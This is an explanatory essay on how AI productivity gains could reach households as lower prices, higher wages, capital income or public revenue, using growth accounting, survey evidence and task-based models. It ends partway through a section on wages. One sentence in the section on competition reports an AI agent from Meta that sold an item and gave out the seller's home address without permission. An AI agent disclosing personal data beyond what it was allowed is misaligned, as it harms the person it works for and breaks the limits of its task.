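# How AI productivity gains could reach households: prices, wages, capital income and public revenue

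## What a productivity gain is and the four ways it can reach a household

Productivity is how much a firm, an industry or a whole economy produces from the inputs it uses. A law office that drafts the same contracts in fewer hours has become more productive, and so has a call centre that settles more complaints with the same staff. Artificial intelligence may raise productivity across much of the economy, as electricity and the computer did. The gains can reach households in four ways: as lower prices, as higher pay, as income from owning capital, or as taxes that governments return in services and payments. Economists disagree about how much households will receive in each way, and about which of the four will work without help from policy. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

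### Measuring the gain

Labour productivity, the more familiar measure, is output per hour worked. It is easy to compute, but it also rises when firms give workers more equipment, which somebody has to pay for. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. TFP growth is the gain available to share, because it is extra output that needed no extra labour or capital.

Labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) can grow at very different rates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in US private business outside farming grew 2.2% in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled mix of workers contributed 0.4, and TFP growth contributed 0.8, with the remaining difference due to rounding. TFP growth also includes the effects of economies of scale and the movement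 of resources between firms, so it is not a pure measure of new technology.

A household gains when its real income rises, meaning that its income buys more. A worker whose pay rises 3% while prices also rise 3% is no better off. If pay stays the same and prices fall 3%, the worker is about 3% better off.

### Where the gain can go

Across the economy as a whole, what buyers spend on output becomes somebody's income, because one firm's purchases are another firm's sales. Call the price of output P and its quantity Y. Workers supply L hours at a wage w, and owners supply capital K at a return R. Then, leaving taxes aside for a moment:

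PY = wL + RK

The labour share, written sL, is the part of this income that goes to workers. The capital share, sK, is the remainder. Now let everything change a little, and write g for percentage growth:

g(P) + g(Y) = sL × [g(w) + g(L)] + sK × [g(R) + g(K)]

Moving the quantities to the left and the prices to the right gives:

g(Y) − sL × g(L) − sK × g(K) = sL × g(w) + sK × g(R) − g(P)

The left side is the growth of output minus the growth of inputs, which is TFP growth. In words:

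> TFP growth = labour share × wage growth + capital share × growth in capital's return − price growth

In *Notes on Growth Accounting*, Barro (1998) derived the version of the identity without a price term using only the fact that output equals incomes, and noted that Jorgenson and Griliches had earlier extended it to changing prices. He assumed nothing about how competitive markets are or how firms combine people and machines, so the identity holds for a monopolist as well as for a corner shop. Because it is only an accounting identity, it cannot be used to predict which term will change.

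Suppose total factor productivity (TFP) rises 1% in an economy where workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital receive 40%. If the whole gain goes to wages, they rise 1.7%. If it all goes to capital, the return on capital rises 2.5%. If neither wages nor the return on capital changes, prices fall 1%. One group can also gain more than the whole amount at another's expense. With prices steady, wages could fall 1% while the return on capital rose 4%, and the average of the two changes, weighted by income share, would still be 1%.

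Every gain therefore goes to workers, owners or buyers, and most people are more than one of these. Fernald and Neiman (2003), in *Measuring Productivity Growth in Asia*, wrote the same identity with wages and returns already adjusted for prices. That version has no separate price term, because a fall in prices raises everyone's real wage and real return. Whether a gain arrives as cheaper goods or as higher pay at steady prices depends partly on the central bank. The difference still matters a good deal to anyone living on a fixed dollar income.

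Fernald and Neiman point out that the capital term includes economic profit, the income a firm has left after covering the ordinary cost of its capital. The term therefore combines the return that a data centre must earn before anyone will build it with the extra income of a firm that faces little competition. The profit part can be large. In Singapore, TFP growth computed from wages and the cost of capital exceeded TFP growth computed from quantities by about 2¼ percentage points a year. Fernald and Neiman traced about two-thirds of that gap to payments to capital, and argued that big profits and government-directed credit lay behind it. Barro notes that some capital income may also leave the country when foreigners own the capital.

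Government has no separate term in this calculation. It takes its revenue from workers through income and payroll taxes, from owners through taxes on profits and dividends, and from buyers through sales taxes. Barro works through several such cases and finds that taxes on wages or company earnings don't change the growth calculation, as long as incomes are counted before tax. Public revenue is in this sense a second step, since somebody has to receive the gain before a government can tax it.

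### One service at $100

An AI-using firm is one that buys AI to produce something else. Such a firm might sell a service for $100, of which $60 goes to wages, $25 to other inputs and $15 to profit. If the wages and inputs all vary with the number of units sold, marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is $85. The markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost, is 100/85, or about 1.18.

The firm now adopts AI that saves $12 of labour on each unit. The AI supplier (a firm that sells models, computing power or chips) charges $2 per unit. That leaves $10 to share, and the table shows the four pure cases. The last case applies the 21% federal tax on corporate profits to the extra $10 and ignores tax on the original $15.

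| Who receives the $10 | Price | Wages | Other inputs, with AI | Owners' profit | Extra tax | Wages as share of the firm's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $60 | $25 | $15 | – | 80% |
| Buyers | $90 | $48 | $27 | $15 | – | 76% |
| Workers | $100 | $58 | $27 | $15 | – | 79% |
| Owners | $100 | $48 | $27 | $25 | – | 66% |
| Owners, then taxed | $100 | $48 | $27 | $22.90 | $2.10 | 66% |

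When buyers receive the whole gain, cost and price both fall by $10, and pass-through is complete. Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that appears in the price the customer pays. The owners still earn $15 a unit, and the markup rises slightly to 1.20 because marginal cost is now $75.

In the workers' row, hourly pay rises by about 21%, because the firm spreads $58 of wages over a fifth fewer hours for each unit. Total wages per unit still fall by $2. The raise goes to workers who keep their hours, and those whose hours the firm no longer needs get none of it unless the firm sells more or they find work elsewhere.

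If the owners keep the $10, profit per unit rises by two-thirds, the markup rises to 1.33 and pass-through is zero. The Treasury then collects $2.10 of that in tax, which it can spend on people who don't work for the firm, own it or buy from it.

The last column shows the workers' share of the firm's own income, which is its price less what it pays other firms ($75 at the start). That share falls in every row, including the one where buyers get the entire gain, so a falling labour share is poor evidence on its own that owners have kept the gain.

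Real firms will fall somewhere between the rows. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, notes that even a complete monopolist normally wants to charge less when its costs fall, so the pure owners' case should be rare. The supplier could also charge something other than $2. If it charged $8, only $4 would remain for everyone else. The customer may also be another business, in which case a $10 price cut lowers that business's costs, and the saving is divided again one step closer to the household.

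### Who gains by which route

If three people each buy this service once a month, a $10 price cut saves each of them $120 a year, whatever they earn or own.

Lower prices may be the only private route by which gains can reach a retired renter with no shares, since this person has no wage to rise and no profit to draw. The remaining route is public, through pensions, health care and other payments. The benefit from lower prices is also limited, because the renter's largest bill is probably the rent, which AI may do little to lower. US Social Security benefits also rise each year with consumer prices, so if AI only slows inflation, the annual increase shrinks too.

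A wage earner who owns no shares can gain through lower prices and higher pay. Higher pay depends on whether they work where the productivity gain arises, or whether competition for workers raises pay at other employers too. They are also the most exposed to loss, because the $12 saving was previously paid to someone as wages.

A shareholder can gain without working for the firm or buying anything from it, in proportion to the shares they hold. Someone who owns a thousandth of the firm has a claim on one cent of each extra $10. Many households own shares through a pension fund, but a claim of that size will not replace a salary.

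### How large the gain is so far

US productivity growth has picked up modestly. Total factor productivity grew 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019. Its growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to a preliminary estimate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in March 2026. The newest annual figure is for labour productivity, which rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

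Quarterly figures vary too much for any single one to be reliable evidence. Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), while unit labour costs (what employers pay in wages and benefits per unit of output) fell at a 0.7% rate. These figures imply that hourly compensation rose about 2.9%, more slowly than output per hour. In the first quarter, hourly compensation had grown faster than productivity, at 2.1% compared with 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau had initially estimated that quarter's productivity growth at 0.8%.

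It is unclear how much of the recent rise in US productivity growth is due to AI. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. If that faster growth lasted a decade, income per person would end up 7% higher than otherwise. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates. Syverson also found that sectors that had adopted AI more widely by 2025 had a bigger improvement in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. It looks much stronger without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, though Syverson acknowledges that excluding a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically weak.

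Firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on retraining and reorganising, and standard accounts record the expense but not the asset it creates. Measured productivity can therefore understate the true gain for years and overstate it later.

Another approach is to survey executives. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the panels in the first three countries and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. Executives chose among five bands for AI's effect on their own firm's employment and on its productivity, defined as sales per employee. The researchers converted the bands to numbers, counting a change of under 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%.

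About 69% of the firms were using AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Because firms answered in coarse bands, the second decimal place means little, but the order of magnitude is clear enough. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

The executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cutting employment by 0.7%. So roughly half of the expected productivity gain would come from producing more, and the other half from employing fewer people. The reduction in employment amounts to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. A subsample of British firms expected about two-thirds of their own reduction to come from hiring less. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3%, followed by the British at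 1.9% and the Germans and Australians at 0.9%.

Executives in the panels have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, which gives these forecasts some credibility. However, the accuracy of three-year forecasts about AI is not yet known, and the forecasts are changing quickly. In under a year, the British panel's expected job loss rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. The survey also leaves out firms that do not exist yet and any hiring that follows when households spend their gains. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

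Sales per employee also overstates the gain available to share. In the $100 example, the firm needs 20% less labour per unit, so sales per employee rise 25%, but the gain to share is only 10% of the price.

In a separate survey of 734 US finance chiefs, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat larger gain to date. They estimated that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025 alone. The implied gains for 2026 were 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at firms with 500 or more workers. Some of this may not be extra output, because revenue per employee can also rise when a firm raises its markup. The finance chiefs believed that AI had helped more than their revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference to sales that had not yet arrived and quality improvements that revenue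 does not capture. Most of the AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training, and the median small firm planned to spend $12,500 in 2026.

Model predictions vary far more than the survey results. Yotzov and colleagues cite Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to US TFP over ten years, and a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, compounding to about 16%. The executives' figure of 1.4% over three years, a little under half a point a year, falls between the two.

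## The view that households gain mainly through lower prices

Many economists expect AI's gains to reach households as lower prices, because they think most of the gains from earlier inventions did. The heads of several AI companies predict much larger price drops, and technology trade associations repeat this prediction to legislators. All of these predictions depend on competition, which can force sellers to pass on lower costs whether or not they want to.

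### How competition passes on a saving

Suppose the firm in the $100 example is the first in its market to adopt AI. If it keeps its price at $100 after its marginal cost falls to $75, it earns $25 a unit instead of $15.

That extra $10 lasts until a rival buys the same AI. The rival can then charge $95, take some of the first firm's customers and still make $20 on each sale. The first firm has to match the price or lose business, and once both charge $95, either can win customers by cutting its price to $92. At about $90, both are back to earning $15 on each sale. If they need that much to cover offices and other fixed costs, the price stops falling there, and customers get the whole $10.

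The process breaks down if the first firm can keep the technology to itself, or if customers don't bother to switch. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks AI could help customers switch. In *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*, Pringle (2026) reports Siegel's argument that banks, phone companies and insurers have long profited from customers who stay on a poor rate because changing is a chore. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, could compare offers, negotiate and switch. Siegel predicted something similar about internet shopping more than 25 years ago, and concedes that the results were mixed because people still had to act themselves. The agents are also unreliable so far. Pringle mentions one from Meta that sold an item in Toronto and gave out the seller's home address without permission.

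### What innovators kept in the past

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to the innovators. He treated innovation as a fall in production costs, measured by productivity growth. The innovator at first keeps a fraction of the saving as extra profit, which shrinks as imitators arrive. Using data on US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators first keep about 7% of the saving and judged that this profit shrinks by around 20% a year. On an invention that saves $100 a year, the innovator would keep $7 in the first year and less than $1 by the tenth, while the saving continues.

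Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovator's share of the gains comes to 2.2%. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economists' blog Cafe Hayek, concluded that society "pays a paltry $2.20 for every $100 worth of welfare" it gets from innovation. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains.

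Nordhaus's figure is the best historical evidence for the price view, but it is weaker than it looks. Productivity growth includes many improvements that nobody owned, such as better ways of organising a warehouse, so the average share that innovators kept will be lower than the share a firm keeps on a product it controls. The figure also doesn't show how everyone else received the other 98%. US consumer prices rose about sevenfold between 1948 and 2001, so households mostly gained because their pay rose faster than prices. Economists often describe this as consumers getting the benefit, even though it mostly came as higher pay.

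AI innovators may also keep a larger share of the gains at first, and lose it more slowly, than the average innovator of the last century. A leading model costs a great deal to build but comparatively little to run for one more customer. A supplier must therefore price above marginal cost to recover the cost of building it, and an imitator has to spend heavily before it can undercut anyone. Average cost falls as sales grow, which favours a few large firms. However, the steep fall in model prices so far suggests that suppliers do compete.

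Only a large change would overturn Nordhaus's conclusion, however. By the same arithmetic, if innovators' profits eroded by 5% a year instead of 20%, their share would roughly double, to between 4% and 5%. If they also kept 35% of the saving at first instead of 7%, their share would still be only a little over a fifth.

### The abundance argument

Technology leaders expect prices to fall much further than they have in the past. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), wrote that people can afford a good life either by getting more money or because "prices fall (which makes everyone wealthier)". Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, something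 that costs $100 today would cost about $3 after ten years.

He reasons that labour is the main cost at many stages of production. If robots build a house from materials that other robots have mined, the house costs little more than hiring the robots, and that cost also falls if robots make the robots.

Altman still holds this view. At a town hall in January 2026, he said AI would be "massively deflationary" and make things "radically cheaper", according to Tangermann's sceptical report, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*. In March he spoke of making intelligence "too cheap to meter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Elon Musk has gone further and predicted that money won't matter in 2036. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money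 future got mocked*).

Economists who take the idea seriously tend to scale it down. In the GovAI seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale said he did not read Altman's essay literally, and guessed that Altman would say he had been right if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy. Even then, productivity across the whole economy would grow by about 9% a year, compared with 2.1% in the latest annual figure for US labour productivity.

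The investor Marc Andreessen makes the starkest version of the argument in a post quoted by Landymore, writing that a world where AI makes wages crash is also one where prices "crash to near zero". But by the accounting identity for productivity gains, if wages fall 10% while productivity and the return on capital stay the same, and workers receive 60% of income, prices fall by only 6%. A worker is then about 4% worse off, and productivity would have to rise 4% to make up the loss. Someone living on savings gains with or without that rise. Falling prices therefore help wage earners only if enough of the fall comes from higher productivity, which Andreessen assumes will go "through the roof".

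The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, makes a more modest case in *AI Is an Economic Engine Propelling Productivity and Wages Up* (2025). The association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, compares AI to the car, which cut the effective price of distance, and says AI is now cutting the price of drafting, searching and coding. He calls consumers "the big winners". The association has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Wagener does say that it depends on competition. Prices follow costs down "in competitive markets", he writes, and competition policy should keep markets open to new entrants.

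So far the AI boom has pushed the general price level up slightly. Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis estimated that it added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation (the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, excluding food and energy) over the previous year, according to Fortune (2026). Abecasis expects the same over the following year, and Goldman expects AI to lower inflation only later. That timing is consistent with the abundance argument, since firms have to build data centres before anyone can use them, but it isn't evidence for the argument.

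### Gains that no price index records

A consumer price index tracks what households pay, so it doesn't capture improvements to a chatbot that stays free. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes a similar problem with AI features that companies add to existing software without changing the price. In principle, statisticians should count these improvements as price cuts, but their quality adjustments are often too coarse or too slow to catch them. GDP also omits the time people save on chores and paperwork at home, as well as some of the harms of AI, including data breaches, lost privacy and the effects on writers and artists whose work trained the models.

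Consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a good above what they pay for it, is one way to measure these gains. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking American users of generative AI whether they would give up all such tools for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who accepted at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average payment users would need, called their willingness to accept. Someone who gives up a paid subscription also stops paying for it, so this amount should already be net of the price.

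In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month, based on 1,908 usable responses, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this is $172 billion a year. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024.

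These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user in March would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents would not have done so even for $500. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. But the median has risen quickly, from 52 cents in a small survey in December 2024.

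Respondents were also answering a hypothetical question, and people often name different sums when real money is at stake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a similar bias in every survey would affect the trend less than the level. Some of their choices make the total too low, since they count any value above $500 as $500 and leave people over 64 out of their user count. But nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and those users value it more. Part of the value they measure may therefore come from an easier or better-paid job, which overlaps with the gain from wages.

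Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025, and conclude that users receive most of the value, much as Nordhaus would predict. But low revenue is reassuring only if it is enough to keep suppliers in business. Tangermann describes OpenAI as burning through billions of dollars each quarter, so investors are paying for part of what users now receive. Users could lose some of that benefit if suppliers raise prices or cut back their free versions.

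### The appeal of lower prices, and the problem of rent

Lower prices benefit people who have no job and own no shares, such as some retired renters, who would not gain from higher wages or capital income. Households don't have to apply, and no legislature has to pass a new tax or agree on who deserves the money. This appeals to people who distrust government or doubt that it will act in time.

Altman himself does not think lower prices are enough. *Moore's Law for Everything* warns that most people will end up worse off than today if policy doesn't adapt, and proposes taxing companies and land to share the wealth. He summed up his policy as "Make everybody an owner" at the GovAI seminar.

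One objection is that households cannot pay rent with consumer surplus, which is correct for free services. A person on a low income might want $100 to give up a chatbot for a month and still not have $100. The surplus improves their life, but it cannot be added to their wages as if it were cash. It is also small for the median user, at $11, which is less than 1% of a monthly rent of $1,400.

A free service leaves a household more money for rent when it replaces something the household used to buy, such as a tutor or a tax preparer. The survey does not separate those savings from convenience or enjoyment. Price cuts on things people already pay for are even more useful, because $10 saved on one bill can go toward another. Free chatbots alone are therefore not enough to support the price view, which also needs AI to make ordinary purchases cheaper.

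Even then, some of the savings could go to landlords. Where a city adds few homes, tenants who save on everything else can bid more for the same flats. Altman's example of a cheap robot-built house is "on land you already own", which tenants don't have. In February 2025 he predicted that many goods would become dramatically cheaper while land could rise sharply in price, according to Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments*. Altman also says that housing, health care and higher education have become much more expensive in recent decades, even as televisions and computers got cheaper.

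## The view that households gain mainly through higher wages

The case for higher wages depends on people remaining scarce, because AI can't add more of them. If machines make everything else plentiful, the work that still needs a person limits how much anyone can produce, and employers have to pay more for it.

The usual example is farming. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) notes that farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% today. Machines replaced nearly all of those jobs. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher, workers still receive around two-thirds of national income by his estimate, and the companies that make combine harvesters are a tiny part of the economy. Farmers now receive about 10 cents a pound for corn, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs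 around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need many workers.

### When automation raises wages

Economists analyse this with a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. An insurer, for example, has to record claims, check them, talk to upset customers and settle disputes, and it uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and records ten claims an hour costs $3 a claim, so the insurer switches to software for that task once the software costs less than that.

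When AI takes over some of the work of insurance clerks, it affects wages in opposite directions. The clerks look for work in the remaining tasks, and the extra competition lowers pay there. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the saving also makes insurance cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the difference elsewhere, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This is the productivity effect. AI may also create new tasks, as computers created the work of repairing them.

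The average real wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so it rises when the increase in output per hour outweighs any fall in the share. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 10%. If the labour share drops from 60% to 57%, the average wage rises 4.5%, but if the share drops to 54%, the wage falls 1%.

Benjamin Jones argues that workers do best when AI is far better than they are at the tasks it takes over. Software that records a claim for $2.90, slightly less than a clerk costs, displaces about as many clerks as software that does it for 3 cents. But the $2.90 software saves the insurer almost nothing, so it creates little extra demand to help the clerks find other work. Jones expects most AI to be much cheaper than people wherever it works, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages.

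New tasks could matter as much as the savings. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the modelled labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new work for people, and at about 60% if new tasks balance the lost ones. The simulation assumes a number of new tasks because nobody knows how many AI will create.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. A standard production function with a constant elasticity is:

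Y = [(BK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (AL)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and B and A are how productive each of them is. In competitive markets, income then divides as follows:

capital share / labour share = (BK / AL)^((σ−1)/σ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1. If machines become ten times as productive, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share falls to a tenth of its previous level. Machines produce far more, but the price of what they do falls even faster. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is +0.5 and capital's share rises.

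The table starts with output of 100, of which workers receive 60. Capital then becomes ten times as productive, while the amounts of capital and labour stay the same.

| Elasticity | Output | Labour income | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 10 | 94% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 60% |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 236 | 32% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output could never exceed 167, however good the machines became, and nearly all of it would go to workers. Wages rise in every row, even the one where the labour share falls by almost half. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages can fall in a model where workers and AI also share ordinary capital, such as buildings. In that model, more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but lowers wages only when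 it is above about 3. AI is then so similar to labour that adding it is like adding more workers to the same buildings.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output by more than enough to compensate. This estimate is fragile because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes if capital is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. They also assume competitive markets, and accept that wages would fall if the labour share were shrinking because firms had gained market power.

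The table leaves out displacement because it only covers machines getting better at tasks they already do. Real automation also moves tasks from people to machines, which pushes income towards capital. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated both effects for US private business in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). (Charles Jones and Benjamin Jones are different economists, but they largely agree.) Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

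Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. Capital's share of income would have fallen to at most 0.4% by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Workers would have received almost all income, but the economy would have had essentially no TFP growth. If the AI tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the economy would still have lost at least 45% of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers very preliminary. In their January draft, machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. A later version lowers this to 3 points.

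An elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 does not guarantee rising wages. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), tasks are complements, so improving machines push wages up, but workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly, and wages stagnate.

### Weak links

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". For example, a brittle rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well the rest of it worked. Similarly, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the owner 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

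Weak links, the tasks that AI can't yet automate, can raise the pay of the people who do them. Charles Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, and that they earn more, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating even 75% of their tasks can make the remaining 25% more valuable. Jones gives Uber drivers as a counterexample, because a self-driving car does their whole job.

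Weak links also limit how much AI can add to the economy. If machines became infinitely good at a group of tasks that now receives a share s of all spending, Jones and Tonetti show that output would grow by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Half of all paid work makes up a third of GDP, and with the same elasticity, making that work unlimited and free would raise output by 50%.

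Computing is the best evidence that a technology can spread everywhere without taking a growing share of income. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Charles Jones uses a different measure, which fell from about 3% to 2%. He suggests AI could follow the same path, because "the thing that commands the high prices are the bottlenecks".

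This is good evidence against the idea that most of the income must go to AI itself, but it doesn't show that workers will get it. Capital's total share of US private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, so the share of income that computers lost did not, on balance, go to labour. The computing data also stop before most of the spending on AI data centres.

### How fast wages would grow

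Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the future. In the model, research produces ideas that make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, including some research tasks. They set the elasticity at 0.5 and assume that machines improve 5 percentage points a year faster than people, who improve at 0.5% a year. They choose most of the other numbers to match the US economy since 1950.

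In this simulation, growth in output per person rises from 1.4% a year in 2020 to 1.8% in 2040 and 2.4% in 2060. The acceleration leaves people only 4% richer in 2040 than they would otherwise have been, and 19% richer in 2060. Charles Jones lowered the 2060 figure to 15% in a May update. Capital's share settles near 37% in the main case, so wages would grow roughly in line with output. Weak links protect workers' share of the gains but keep those gains small for decades.

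The results depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes the slow growth in Charles Jones's model almost entirely to the elasticity, which the post gives as 0.2, rather than to the pace at which machines take over tasks, around 2% a year. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports Jones's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour, at 50% of inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The formula for infinitely good machines gives the same gain at an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5 the gain would be 100%, and at 0.75 output would be eight times as large.

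It is unclear which value is right. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys in which the typical estimate for capital and labour is about 0.5, and argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States. Part of the difference may be because firms move tasks to machines over time, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves are. But Jones and Tonetti calculate that an elasticity above about 0.82 would make growth accelerate much faster.

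The pace of technical change matters too. In one model run in Charles Jones's May slides, Moore's Law applies to every kind of machine. Growth reaches up to 13% a year, and output per person rises to as much as 23.5 times its trend within about forty years.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that decades of data can show how quickly AI will automate work. He objects that the Jones–Tonetti model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, when companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own improvement. AI may also change the model's parameters, for example by helping scientists combine earlier work.

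Coey writes about growth, and his suggestions have mixed implications for wages. If bottlenecks attract the most research, the tasks that pay people best are also the ones companies try hardest to automate. He proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, which would speed up growth but compete directly with human workers. But he also suggests that people and AI may do many bottleneck tasks together, in which case better AI would make those people more productive and could raise their pay.

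### Builders, replaced workers and everyone else

Average wages can rise while many people's pay falls. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three groups: those who can build AI, such as machine learning engineers; those whose work AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders; and those, such as nurses, who don't build AI and aren't replaced by it but benefit from using it. In their model, workers produce AI, so AI companies compete with other employers for engineers.

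This competition makes builders' pay grow faster than the economy, while nurses' pay grows at the same rate as the economy. Replaced workers earn only what it would cost to have AI do the same work, so their pay falls as AI gets better.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with three groups of equal size that start on equal pay. Firms start to use AI when its productivity reaches 2 on the model's scale, and by about 3.5 it has taken over all the replaceable work outside the AI industry. Over that range, their formulas imply that total output rises 10%, builders' pay rises 65%, nurses' pay rises 10%, and replaced workers' pay falls 45%.

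After that, the replaced workers all have jobs helping to build AI, and their pay grows with the economy again. But AI's productivity would have to rise another sixfold before they earned as much as they did at the start. If building AI requires none of their skills, or if AI can do their part of that work too, their pay never recovers.

According to Jackson and Kanik, retraining moves people into better-paid work building AI, but it doesn't narrow the pay gap between workers who build AI and workers it replaces. Having more builders makes AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of the workers it replaces.

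A monopoly in AI production would slow all of this down. A single producer charges more and sells less AI, so replaced workers lose less, builders gain less, and the producer keeps part of the gain as profit. If nobody compensates them, replaced workers are better off with a monopoly. But total output is higher under competition, and with the right transfers every group of workers could come out ahead. This complicates the case for lower prices, since competition between AI suppliers helps customers partly by undercutting workers who do the same work as AI.

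The percentages come from a deliberately simple example, not a forecast. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so the harm appears entirely as lower pay. It also fixes nurses' share of income. If their work were harder to replace with other inputs, as in the weak-links argument, their pay would grow faster than the economy.

### The work that has to remain

The wage view depends on there still being important tasks that AI cannot do more cheaply than people. Without them, the view can fail even if people stay good at their jobs. For example, if AI records insurance claims for $1 each and customers see no difference, a clerk who records ten an hour can earn at most $10 an hour.

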